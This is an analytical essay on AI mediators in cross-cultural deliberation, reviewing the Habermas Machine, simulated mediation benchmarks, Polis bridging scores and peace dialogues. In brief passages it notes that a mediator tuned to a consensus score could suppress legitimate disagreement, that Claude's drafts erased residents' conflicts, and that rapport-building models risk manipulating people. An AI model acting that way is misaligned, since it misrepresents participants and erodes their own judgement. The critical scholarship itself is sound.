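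In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that a reward model may be less accurate for people who most naturally write in non-standard English or another language. It is reassuring that the machine worked as well with the representative sample, even though people over 65 were scarce in the training data. But this is weaker evidence for an isiZulu speaker near Durban, who has far less in common with the training population than a retired teacher in Leeds does.

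An organiser who wanted to use the machine in another country, or across several, would have a fair amount to redo.

| Part of the system | What it took from the UK | What to do elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Rankings by UK residents, in English | Retrain on local rankings and compare predictions with real rankings in each language |
| Generative model | Group statements that UK residents rated highly | Collect new ratings, and ask whether people accept a direct "we believe" paragraph at all |
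| Opinions | Short private texts | Test spoken testimony, stories and answers that a family gives together |
| Measure of stance | English sentences | Rebuild it in each language and check it against people's own ratings |
| Questions | UK issues that the designers had screened | Let participants choose and word the questions |
| Human comparison | Untrained or briefly trained UK residents | Compare with experienced local mediators |

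However good the model, private individual opinions could be a poor starting point among people who decide together, like the tribe in Panikkar's story.

The reward model is the most urgent to check, and checking it takes fairly little extra work because participants rank statements anyway. An organiser can compare those rankings with the predicted ones, separately for each language group. Overall accuracy isn't enough, as the election in Esch showed. It would be better to rerun the election with the real rankings, count how often a different statement wins, and identify whose misread preferences caused the change.

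Translating everything into English first would avoid retraining, but would carry translation errors into the ballots. Another shortcut is to prompt a general-purpose multilingual model instead of training a special one. When the researchers tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model than Chinchilla, it did worse than their system, apparently because it had not been trained on people's rankings. Today's models may well have closed that gap, but without local rankings they would still have to predict what people in Durban prefer from their cultural default.

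The most promising safeguard in the 2026 paper is to let participants see and correct the machine's predictions. Emine would read, in Turkish, that the system predicts she will like quiet after ten, and she could correct it if that is wrong. When a prediction is uncertain, the system could also ask her a question or treat the prediction as a range of possible rankings.

### A thousand residents at a hundred tables

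Tessler and colleagues present the 2026 paper as a response to James Fishkin's "trilemma". Democratic reforms try to give everyone an equal voice, include as many people as possible and have them think carefully, but usually manage only two of these. On equality, they argue that people can inspect the election rule and that a community could change it to give minorities more weight. This is an advantage over asking a chatbot for a fair summary, because nobody can see how the chatbot weighed the different views.

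All the experiments used small groups, so the developers' proposal for wider participation is more speculative. They worry that a thousand opinions might produce a short, bland statement, or one that includes opinions nobody expressed. They suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding a common statement at each, and then combining the statements ten at a time until one remains. People could inspect the text at every stage.

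Who sits where matters a great deal. If 100 of the residents speak Turkish and the organiser spreads them evenly, each table has one. If a table's statement leaves out that person's point, the next round cannot recover it, because that round uses only the table statements. If the Turkish speakers sit together, the statements from ten tables can include their point, but they don't deliberate with anyone else until later. Esch faced the same choice with human facilitators, and software that drafts faster doesn't remove it.

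The original machine adds no information beyond what participants already know and does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. The developers propose adding an AI source of expert information and a coach that helps people put their views into words. A coach might help people who find writing hard, but it could also lead everybody to argue in the same style. The developers also acknowledge a risk of manipulation when a machine builds rapport with one person at a time.

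### Did people trust the text or the machine?

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg replied to the study in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they argue that participants may have trusted the machine because it seemed objective, and that it may have seemed so because participants misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. Henrik Skaug Sætra adds, in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, that people who assume a statement is neutral may not examine it closely.

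Perceived objectivity could account for some of the machine's small lead over human mediators. It can't explain why people preferred the statements that took account of their critiques, since a machine wrote both those and the alternatives. It also doesn't fit the rounds in which a human's statement brought a group together. Researchers could test the effect directly by showing the same statement to two sets of people and telling only one set that a machine wrote it.

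The worry is more serious between cultures than within one. If a French mediator drafts a compromise between French and Romanian participants, everyone can see that the mediator is French and allow for it. A model's leanings are harder to see, and people who think it has none will not look for them.

### Agreement as a target

Several political theorists object to the machine's purpose. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, warns that a generator of consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement and whose moral views it includes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, restates Volpe's argument from Habermas's own theory. People who argue in earnest have to be open to agreement, but that doesn't mean someone should design the discussion to produce it.

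Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes a similar case in more detail. He points out that Habermas, writing in 2022, considered consensus unattainable and held that no topic or procedure should be beyond challenge. In the experiments, by contrast, a language model generated the questions from the designers' examples, and the designers removed any questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Participants contributed at only four points, always alone, and the process always ended with a winning statement.

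Some of these problems are easy to fix. Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could bring its own questions. His criticism that the machine simply adds up satisfaction fits an earlier DeepMind system better, since the 2024 version counts ranked ballots. The developers also reply that common ground need not mean a shared opinion. A statement can record where a group agrees and disagrees, and people may endorse it as a fair account of their views.

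That reply is sound in principle, but tuning for endorsement works against statements that describe a disagreement, such as the one over the nurse. The simulated election may remove them before anyone sees them. The researchers could check how often such statements reach the participants. They could also put "none of these" on the ballot, so that a group could end without a statement.

The lack of contact between participants is harder to fix, because it is part of the method. Sætra points out that the study did not measure whether people came to trust, respect or understand one another. The developers answer that, in later surveys, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure. But these are self-reports, which were too favourable at Europolis. Privacy also has benefits, since people may write things they would not say to a neighbour's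 face. Of the three aims of dialogue, the experiments give good evidence about agreement, some about a fair hearing, and very little about mutual understanding.

Other proposals would keep the drafting and give people more control over the result. Zaghouani wants each clause to show which contributions it came from. To test such a link, the system would delete a contribution, draft again, and check whether the clause disappears. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresent them, every draft would include a statement of an unresolved conflict, and humans would have a veto. So far this is only a proposal. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that such texts should work like a compass, helping a group see where it might go, and should never bind it. That limit seems sensible for any statement that people reached without speaking to each other.

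### Who would accept the invitation

The UK participants had already agreed to take part in a study for pay, whereas an assembly has to persuade people to come. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested whether mentioning AI makes that harder. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each respondent was shown six tasks in an online deliberation, drawn from a set of twelve that included summarising, fact-checking and translating. The survey randomly attributed three to AI and three to humans, then asked how interested the respondent would be in such a session.

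Fewer people were willing to take part when AI did the task (40.02 per cent) than when humans did it (47.44 per cent). Fewer also expected a good-quality discussion with AI (47.53 per cent, compared with 56.90 per cent with humans). People were especially wary of AI for summarising and organising arguments, which is close to what the Habermas Machine does, but they rated AI and humans about the same for checking facts.

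The reluctance was strongest among people who saw AI as risky for society, and small or absent among those who saw benefits in it. Income and education made no clear difference to people's willingness. Of the 761 respondents who had turned down at least one session outright, 45 per cent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with humans.

The German and British results can both be true, since people may dislike the idea of a machine mediator and then like its work. But they decide whether to join before they see that work. At the German rates, 474 of every 1,000 people invited would be willing to join a session run by humans, and 400 would be willing to join one run by AI. The missing 74 would mostly be people who are wary of AI, and an organiser who checked only quotas for age or education would not notice their absence. Organisers could ask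 invitees about their attitude to AI and balance the group accordingly, which would matter most if the assembly were discussing technology.

Stated interest is only a rough guide to who would come, and attitudes may have changed since early 2025. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also caution that attitudes to AI vary by country, so the gap found in Germany may be larger or smaller elsewhere, and they call for comparisons between countries. Those comparisons would be more useful if researchers also asked people who don't speak the local language whether they would come without an interpreter. The questionnaire was in German, so the survey probably reached few such people.

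## Experiments that cross a cultural border

The British experiments tested a mediator on people who shared a country and a language. Only a few controlled studies vary culture, and in most of them people from different cultures never meet. Either people talk to a model that represents the other culture, or models represent both cultures.

### A chatbot that speaks for another culture

*AI as a deliberative partner*, the paper that raised the worry about Western norms of argument, reports an experiment with 605 people, 316 from the United States and 289 from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua. Each participant talked in their own language for 10 to 15 turns with a chatbot based on Meta's Llama. The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that presented views from the other culture, one that represented the participant's own culture, or one that did not deliberate. They measured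 intercultural empathy, which is roughly how much people understand and share the feelings of those from another culture.

Americans who heard Latin American views from a chatbot gained a little empathy, but the effect was indirect. The conversation left them more satisfied and in a better mood, and people who felt that way showed more empathy. Random assignment can show that the chatbot improved their mood, but not that the better mood produced the empathy, because people who are well disposed towards strangers may both enjoy such a chat more and score higher on empathy.

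The researchers found no such effect for Latin Americans. They thought the chatbot's replies were culturally inauthentic, even though it was explicitly instructed to represent a Latin American perspective. Participants could flag a reply as inappropriate and explain why, and their explanations pointed to systematic gaps in how the model portrayed Latin American life.

The people who could check the chatbot's portrayal of Latin Americans found it unconvincing, and most of the Americans probably couldn't check it, so some of them may have come to empathise with an inaccurate portrayal. But the model may also have been less fluent in Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and the comparison treats Brazilians and Nicaraguans as one cultural group. The chatbot conversed with people rather than mediating between them, although a mediator needs the same skill to explain Emine to Marc.

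One remedy is to base the model's words on what particular people have said. Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnvoy*, had three Chinese students in Japan discuss, in Chinese, how a dormitory could prevent conflicts between Chinese and Japanese residents. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the transcript, the students' plan and their self-introductions. The model then spoke for the three, in Japanese, to small groups of Japanese students working on the same problem. It was supposed to tell the group when it was guessing what the Chinese students thought. Other groups instead read the same material in a document.

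Anxiety about meeting Chinese students fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale among those who talked to the model, and by 0.34 among those who read the document. With only 17 Japanese participants, that difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups improved on most measures, but there was no comparison group that didn't receive the Chinese students' views, so the improvement may partly come from spending an afternoon on a task about living together. Hata and colleagues also noticed that participants sometimes relied on the model instead of imagining the other side's perspective themselves, and that its collective voice made it hard to distinguish the three individuals it represented. Two of the three checked its replies, but only after the Japanese students had read them.

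### A simulated quarrel about neighbours

*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates both sides of the conversation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, writes the speakers' parts in 1,661 dialogues of about ten turns. Each speaker has a country and an opinion drawn from the World Values Survey. In one dialogue, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore are choosing a housewarming present when they start to argue about whether heavy drinkers make good neighbours. At a preset turn, Mia receives a hidden instruction to escalate. A mediator model then steps in, and GPT-4o-mini writes the remaining turns.

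To measure whether the mediator helped, the researchers use Milton Bennett's Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity (1986), which ranks attitudes to cultural difference in six stages. The quotations from Marc are invented.

| Score | Stage | Attitude to cultural difference | What Marc might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Denial | Does not notice it | "This is about opening hours. Culture has nothing to do with it." |
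| 1 | Defense | Sees it as us against them | "Here we know how to use a square." |
| 2 | Minimization | Assumes everyone is the same underneath | "Deep down, everybody likes an evening out." |
| 3 | Acceptance | Regards the other view as equally valid | "Her idea of a good evening is as reasonable as mine." |
| 4 | Adaptation | Can reason from within the other view | "If I think of *huzur*, midnight does sound wrong." |
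| 5 | Integration | Moves easily between views | "I'd miss either kind of evening." |

In the theory, the lowest three stages are ethnocentric, and each calls for a different response. A mediator should bring up shared concerns with someone in Defense. This would backfire with someone in Minimization, who already believes everybody is alike and needs to notice that their own habits are particular to them.

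A language model assigns a stage to each turn, and two measures summarise the changes. Trajectory AUC (area under the curve) is higher when progress lasts. Mia is at Defense (1) when the mediator asks what makes a good neighbour, and at Acceptance (3) in both of her remaining turns. The mediator's message is at time 0, and her two turns are at times ½ and 1. Her progress, counted in stages above Defense, rises from 0 to 2 in the first half, which gives an area of 0.5. It stays at 2 in the second half, which adds 1, so she scores 1.5. If she had fallen back to Defense in her last turn, she would have scored 1.0. In the version without a mediator, she stays at Defense, ends with "GOOD BYE!" and scores 0.

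The other measure, a signed Wasserstein distance, accounts for the labelling model's uncertainty. Suppose the model first puts Mia at 70 per cent Defense and 30 per cent Minimization, and later at 10 per cent Defense, 30 per cent Minimization and 60 per cent Acceptance. Her average stage rises from 1.3 to 2.5. The measure adds up how much probability has moved and how far, giving 1.2 here, with a plus sign because the movement is upwards. It can detect a shift even when the most likely stage stays the same.

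Human raters accepted a little under three-quarters of the labels they checked. Some labels are odd. In the unmediated version, for example, Ryan repeats that heavy drinkers can be a plus and that people should be open-minded. The model puts him at Adaptation, the second-highest stage, although he shows no sign of reasoning from Mia's point of view.

Six people also rated 30 of the mediated dialogues. Their ratings correlated with the trajectory score at 0.64 when the question used the theory's definition of Acceptance, but at only 0.37 when it asked whether the mediator had helped the speakers understand each other's positions. The score therefore tracks movement on Bennett's scale fairly well and mutual understanding only loosely.

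### When to speak

Lee and colleagues then asked six models to read a whole dialogue and name the turn at which a mediator should step in. The right answer was always one of six turns, so guessing would succeed about 17 per cent of the time. The models scored between 11 and 36 per cent, and most chose a turn that was too early. Most did worse when asked to reason first. All six models, which included Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were old by late 2026.

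An early answer isn't obviously a mistake. In another dialogue, two teenagers, Kelly from the United States and Omar from Mongolia, disagree about a present and about how much their parents' pride should matter. They repeat their positions from turn 3 to turn 7. The answer marked correct is turn 8, where the script has Omar slip into Denial and say "let's just live and let live". A human mediator could reasonably have stepped in at turn 5 and might have taken turn 8 for a truce. The test partly measures whether a model can find where the hidden instruction was inserted.

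Learning when to step in is easier than learning to mediate. After training on the dialogues, three small models found the right turn 92 to 98 per cent of the time. The two larger models also wrote messages that followed the theory's advice more closely than their untrained versions did. But when both versions stepped in at the right turn, the simulated speakers did not clearly make more progress with the trained one.

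Training also helped much less with countries missing from the training data. When the researchers left out every dialogue involving China, Canada or Japan and tested the models on those dialogues, the two larger models' timing scores fell to 79 and 84 per cent, and the score for their messages dropped from above 4 out of 5 to about 2. Those dialogues make up more than half of the collection, so a smaller training set could explain part of the drop. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when an organiser's residents come from places that the training data barely covers.

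### Whether the script and the scale can be trusted

Unlike people, the simulated speakers have instructions that forbid them to say "You've convinced me" and require the one who escalates to use the language of a particular stage. Ryan begins his reply to the mediator's question with "I appreciate the mediator stepping in." Lee and colleagues repeated parts of the test with models from other companies as mediator, speakers and labeller. The improvement persisted, so it's unlikely that one model was merely rewarding its own style, but the speakers were still models, and all the dialogues were in English. The collection is useful for finding mediators that fail even with cooperative opponents, but it can't show that a mediator would calm Marc.

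Bennett's scale also reflects an ideal. It places in its ethnocentric half anyone who believes that certain values are universal, although many defenders of human rights believe this. Jacques Maritain, who believed that human rights had one true justification, would probably score low, although he was ready to agree on conduct with people who rejected that justification. If the quarrel over the tables really were about opening hours, Marc would be right to leave culture out of it, but the scale would still put him at Denial.

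A high score may also reflect simple politeness. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker may express acceptance to save face or avoid conflict. They also warn against using the scale to suppress legitimate disagreement by calling it ethnocentric. A mediator tuned to raise the score would have some incentive to suppress such disagreement, because Emine could raise her score by conceding that Marc's view is as valid as hers, whether or not she thinks so.

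### Real people and a basketball jersey

Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries for *KODIS* and paired them for a role-play by text message. One played a buyer who had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed that the wrong one had arrived. The other played a seller who was sure it was the right one. Each had posted a bad review of the other, and they argued over a refund, the reviews and who should apologise. GPT-4 filled in when no partner turned up in time. In about 18 per cent of the disputes between humans, someone walked away, although doing so cost them money.

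These disputes had no mediator, and most were between people from the same country. There are 826 pairs of Americans but only 116 that match an American with someone from elsewhere. The data still point to a problem for a mediator that relies on reading emotions. The researchers had GPT-4o score the emotions in each message, and used the scores from American pairs to predict how people felt about the outcome, the process and each other. The predictions explained 24 per cent of the variation among other American pairs, 14 per cent among Mexican pairs and 5 per cent among South African pairs. Hale and colleagues think that GPT-4o probably misread the South Africans and that emotions also play a different part in their disputes. A mediator that steps in when it detects anger could therefore do so at the wrong moments in South African disputes.

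Several studies compare models with human mediators, nearly always beginners. In *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024), blind raters judged GPT-4o's messages at least as good as those of human writers in 84 per cent of 50 invented disputes. The writers belonged to the research team, and neither they nor the raters had experience of mediation. In one dispute, someone asks for their photo to be removed from social media and the other person mocks them. The human writer said the photo must come down because keeping it online was illegal. GPT-4o proposed posting a picture that both would find funny, and the rater preferred that message. It is more diplomatic, but it suggests another picture to someone who had asked only for the photo to be removed.

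In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues used the jersey disputes to test whether a model could tell when to intervene. GPT-4 read 1,782 of them and rated after each exchange how badly the pair needed a mediator. Its ratings averaged 5.5 out of 10 in disputes that ended in a walkout and 3.2 in those that ended in agreement. So even an early model could detect that a conversation was going wrong, which is a fairer test of a mediator's judgement than finding a scripted turn.

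The researchers then put novice human mediators into 98 new disputes. When the mediator spoke, 81 per cent ended in agreement, against 77 per cent when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could be chance. When novices stepped in at about the points where GPT-4o would have, 11 per cent of disputes ended in a walkout, against 29 per cent for the other novices. Hale and colleagues take this as a sign of the model's potential, but calm disputes could help explain the gap. In a calm dispute the novice and the model may both say nothing, which counts as a perfect match, and calm disputes tend to settle anyway. Novices who stepped in for the same reasons as the model also had fewer walkouts. That result is less open to the objection because it leaves out mediators who never spoke.

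*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports a later, live test in which 164 people in the United States played the seller in a dispute with a buyer played by GPT-4o. They had a mediator based on GPT-5, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion more than the novices did. It also suggested more trade-offs, such as a refund for a buyer who cares most about the money, in return for deleting a review that the seller cares most about. The evidence that it helped people reach better deals is only marginal. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's private priorities, which a mediator in an assembly would have to find out by asking.

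One exchange from this experiment contrasts with Ryan's. A human mediator suggested a refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and both sides seemed willing. Then the seller, a real person, wrote, "Actually, you know what. I don't negotiate with customers like this," and the dispute ended in a walkout.

### Mixed groups in Afghanistan and the trial still missing

The closest thing to a proper test took place in Afghanistan in 2022, under Taliban rule. *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 32 online groups, each with two Pashtuns and two Tajiks or Hazaras. The groups spent two hours writing a proposal about the country's frozen assets, then had three days to plan improvements to informal settlements. An AI facilitator took part in 24 randomly chosen groups.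 It sorted comments into issues, ideas and arguments for or against, and followed fixed rules to post questions such as "What are the merits of this idea?" It was not a large language model.

Participants rated how close a relationship they would accept with someone from the other ethnic group, on a scale from 1 (marriage) to 7 (exclusion from the country). The average fell from 3.04 to 2.78 in groups with the facilitator and rose from 2.50 to 3.00 in groups without it, although that rise could be chance. Anxiety about the other ethnic group also fell only in groups with the facilitator. Participants in those groups wrote more and contributed more ideas (26 each, against 20).

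This is encouraging, because the participants came from communities with a long history of violence between them and still had to produce something together. But the evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. The groups without a facilitator started with less prejudice, so some of the contrast may be both sets moving back towards the average. Only eight groups had no facilitator, and the main analysis treats their members as independent even though four people in one conversation influence each other. Sahab and colleagues had no human facilitator for comparison. All the participants had a degree and wrote in English, so the experiment leaves out the people who most need translation.

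None of these studies compares how people from different cultures deliberate together with and without a language model. Such a trial could put people like Marc and Emine into small groups that all use the same machine translation. Some groups would have no mediator, some a language model and some an experienced human, which would separate the effect of mediation from that of translation. The researchers would have to assign and analyse whole groups, and would need many more than eight groups without a mediator. Including groups from a single culture would show whether the model helps more or less when participants come from different cultures.

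Afterwards, researchers could ask each side to explain the other's reasons, which participants in the jersey disputes and the Afghan trial were not asked to do. Researchers should also report the results separately for each culture, because a single average could have hidden the difference between Americans and Latin Americans in the chatbot experiment.

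## Polis-style platforms and peace dialogues

Governments, the United Nations and peace organisations already use online platforms to look for common ground in groups too large or too divided to meet. People write short statements and vote on one another's, and software picks out the statements that several sides support. The best known platform is Polis, which doesn't need a language model.

### From votes to a map

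In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain how the platform they built works. An organiser begins with a broad question, such as "What should change on the square?" Anyone can answer with a short statement. Other participants see the statements one at a time and click "agree", "disagree" or "pass", but they cannot reply.

The software arranges the votes in a table with one row per person and one column per statement. An agreement counts as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

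With 100 statements, each person's votes form a list of 100 numbers. To map these lists, Polis uses principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. If residents who want café tables until midnight also tend to want music and oppose a noise limit, a single line from "lively" to "quiet" can summarize all three votes. Polis uses the two directions with the most variation as the axes of the map, so people who vote alike appear close together.

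Filling in missing votes with averages would leave people who vote rarely near the centre of the map. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cp), where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without the correction.

The software then divides the people on the map into two to five opinion groups, choosing the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. It uses only the votes, not anyone's language or occupation. Emine and Ana, who both dislike the late tables for different reasons, could easily end up in the same group.

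### Scoring agreement across groups

For each statement, Polis estimates the chance that a member of a given group agrees with it:

P(group, statement) = (1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group)

The added 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted, and stop two early votes from looking like unanimity. With hundreds of votes they make almost no difference. Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

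score(statement) = P(group 1, statement) × P(group 2, statement) × … × P(last group, statement)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from the non-profit behind Polis, says that the score should prevent a "tyranny of the majority". Because the score multiplies the levels of support in each group, a small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low. Support of 90, 90 and 10 per cent in three groups gives a score of only 0.08, whereas 75 per cent in all three gives 0.42.

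Ranking statements by how well they are supported across groups that usually disagree is called bridging. A simpler bridging rule, max-min agreement, looks only at the group that likes a statement least:

max-min(statement) = the lowest share of agreement in any group

Suppose two groups of equal size vote on two statements.

| Statement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Max-min | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
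| A | 90% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 0.36 |
| B | 65% | 62% | 63.5% | 62% | 0.40 |

A simple count of votes would put A first, although most of the second group doesn't support it. Both bridging rules put B first.

### A roof terrace in Turkish

Small and colleagues describe the Polis algorithms as "agnostic to language", and say that people could in principle vote on pictures or recordings instead of text. The calculations do use only the votes, but when participants speak several languages, each votes on the version of a statement they read.

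Suppose the first group in the table votes mostly in French and the second mostly in Turkish. Statement B, written in French, is that *terrasses* should close at eleven on weekdays. The machine translates the word as *teras*, which in Turkish usually means a roof terrace. Some Turkish readers think the town wants to stop them using their own roofs after eleven, and their group's support for B falls from 62 to 35 per cent. B's max-min agreement drops to 35 per cent and its Polis score to 0.23, so A ranks first under both rules.

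An organiser could not detect the mistake from the votes, because the Turkish sentence was grammatical and people voted on it sincerely. An organiser who read the French version would conclude that Turkish speakers want the cafés open late, and might attribute this to their culture. If similar errors affected many statements, the map could split participants into two opinion groups only because they had read different translations.

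The organiser can check for this inexpensively by randomly showing bilingual participants either a statement or its translation. If support for the two versions differs greatly, someone should review the translation. Less widely used languages should be checked first, because tests of machine translation found larger gaps between languages than between political groups.

### Taiwan, Finland and three countries by text message

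Translation of statements is optional on Polis. According to the platform's configuration guide, Google's software translates them automatically into the language of the participant's browser, once someone has translated the buttons and instructions into that language by hand. The Computational Democracy Project's *Translations* listed 20 versions of those buttons and instructions in August 2022, including one in Welsh and one for Timor-Leste, but none in Turkish or Arabic. The list has probably grown since then.

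The most famous use of Polis involved only one language. In 2015 Taiwanese activists and officials used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote statements. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained. Participants split into groups for and against Uber, but both groups wanted fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance.

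Wording made a large difference to how people voted. The group against Uber tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. If a small change of wording can turn a divisive statement into a shared one, a translator can make such a change by accident. The map's two axes accounted for 22 and 6.2 per cent of the variation in the votes, so it left out over 70 per cent. The case shows that Polis works in Chinese, but it doesn't show whether Polis works between Chinese and another language.

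In September 2025 the Finnish public innovation fund Sitra asked people about AI in public services on Voxit, a platform previously known as Polis, according to Sitra's *What do you think, Finland?*. Sitra's *Finns expect the use of AI in public services to be transparent* reports that people could take part in Finnish, Swedish or English. Sitra's *Summary* lists 6,429 participants, 194 statements and 352,929 votes. That is far more people than an assembly with interpreters could seat, although over a thousand of them cast only one vote.

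The platform identified an "AI-cautious" group of 3,799 people and an "AI-positive" group of 868. About 77 per cent of the two groups' combined votes supported the statement that AI must not make decisions affecting a person's livelihood, legal protection or health, but only 45 per cent of the AI-positive group agreed. The overall majority is weak evidence of agreement between the groups because one was four times the size of the other.

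The Finnish results also show that the bridging rules can disagree. Support for Finnish and European AI development was 90 per cent in the positive group and 66 per cent in the cautious one. Support for preferring European language models over Chinese and American ones was 78 and 75 per cent. The second statement scores clearly higher on max-min agreement, but the Polis scores are almost equal, at about 0.59 each, because high support in one group can offset lower support in another.

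The division into groups is a choice too. A data analyst who examined the same discussion found three groups instead of two: 38 per cent optimists, 38 per cent sceptics and 24 per cent critical adopters. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can change considerably with the groups, so a narrow lead is weak evidence about Finnish society. Sitra's summary reports agreement by opinion group, not by language, so it can't show whether the Swedish and Finnish versions of a statement got different support.

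The larger figures come from the promoters. The Computational Democracy Project's *Youth Conversations in Bhutan, Pakistan, Timor Leste* describes a United Nations Development Programme campaign that reached more than 30,000 young people from 2020 onwards. Its headline calls this the "largest digital engagement to date in the Global South". In Timor-Leste, members of parliament travelled in electric tuk-tuks to talk with youth leaders, who used Polis on tablets. The campaign sent over 10 million text messages, roughly 300 for each participant. The opening question was about what each country's own government should do, so it invited three national discussions rather than one between young people in different countries.

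### When consensus is a calculation

In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026), a linguistic anthropologist at Leiden University, argues that Polis's developers have changed the meaning of "consensus". They treat it as a pattern that already exists in people's votes and that a computer can find, rather than something people create together by talking. Connor warns that the result may be "illusions of consensus".

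One of her examples is a civic association in a small Dutch city that tried Polis once and gave it up. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, told her that the platform had found consensus on statements with no substantive connection to each other. If all the groups in Esch supported free parking on Sundays, more trees and a later bus, for example, each proposal would score high, but the residents wouldn't have agreed on a plan for the square.

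Connor also examines an experiment in which the developers used an earlier Polis discussion from Bowling Green, Kentucky, and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for new statements likely to get consensus. The residents' most popular statements had been about internet prices, officials with conflicts of interest and traffic on Scottsville Road. For example, 143 people agreed and 4 disagreed that "too many developers who benefit financially are calling the shots". Claude wrote that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Its statements mostly made a general "we" responsible for improving things, while the residents had wanted the local government to act.

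The experiment is good evidence that a drafting model can remove a conflict from a discussion, but its set-up made vague statements likely. Claude worked from its own summary, which had already dropped the street names and internet companies, and the request favored agreement over detail. The developers published the experiment in 2023, and a current model with access to the original comments could surely mention Scottsville Road. Bowling Green's residents never voted on the statements, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted them.

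Nobody from the Computational Democracy Project responded when Connor tried to contact them, but the earlier paper by Small and colleagues contains a partial reply to her main argument. They describe the opinion map as something "to be fed to subsequent processes". In Taiwan, face-to-face discussion and then legislation followed the vote on Polis. On this view, people can use Polis to find where a discussion could usefully start, but they still need to have the discussion.

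If organisers hold that discussion, the reply answers much of the criticism. If they stop at the score, Connor is right, because no one on Polis has to give a reason or respond to one. Emine could post "The town should have asked the neighbourhood" and see that most people in every group agree, but she couldn't make Marc or the mayor tell her why nobody asked. Tessler and colleagues add that platforms like Polis and Remesh, a commercial competitor, can do little with the meaning of what people write, and organisers have begun to use language models for that.

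### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024

The most ambitious combination of voting, translation and drafting was a series of online dialogues for Israelis and Palestinians, held during wartime from April to July 2024. The Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding groups, ran the dialogues, and more than 100 peacebuilders took part. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*, which they call a case study, not research. Andrew Konya works for Remesh, which supplied the platform, and a co-author works for the Alliance.

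After the attack of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza, trust was so low that the organisers began with three separate dialogues instead of a joint meeting: one with Israeli Jews, one with Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and one with Palestinian citizens of Israel, who might not fully identify with either of the other groups. Because of the imbalance of power, the organisers had the Israeli Jews go first, without any encouraging results from the other groups.

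In the separate dialogues, people named their values, their hopes for the future and their red lines, which included both what they would not accept from the other side and what they would not do themselves. Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza drew red lines for each other, and for each of the top three, the other side had named a related limit on its own conduct. For instance, Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had named talk of deporting Palestinians as a red line for themselves.

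The Israeli Jews had set a red line against any justification of the 7 October attack. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed the results, some worried that this would forbid anyone to explain why the attack had happened. The group agreed that a justification claims an act was morally right, while an explanation only says what caused it. Participants could then begin a difficult remark with "I won't justify this, but an explanation is…" This distinction came from people asking each other what a word meant, rather than from a vote or a model. It may have helped the joint dialogue as much as any of the software did.

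### How the statements were made

The four dialogues all followed the same steps, starting with a collective dialogue, an online session in which many people answer open questions and vote on each other's answers. Participants were anonymous and could join live or during the following days. As on Polis, nobody voted on every answer, but Remesh fills in missing votes differently, by predicting each one from the pattern of votes cast. Some of the agreement it reports at this stage is therefore an estimate.

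The team then looked for bridging statements with two methods. One was max-min agreement. But with many subgroups, by age, gender or religiosity for example, a single wrong prediction about one of them could sink a good statement. So the team also used the formula behind Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that shows a reader's note only if people on both political sides find it helpful:

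predicted vote = μ + i(person) + i(statement) + f(person) × f(statement)

Here μ is the general tendency to agree, and i(person) is how readily this person agrees with anything. The last term multiplies two numbers, f(person) and f(statement), which show where the person and the statement fall on the main line of disagreement. The product is positive when both fall on the same side. The term i(statement) is the support for the statement that taking sides does not explain.

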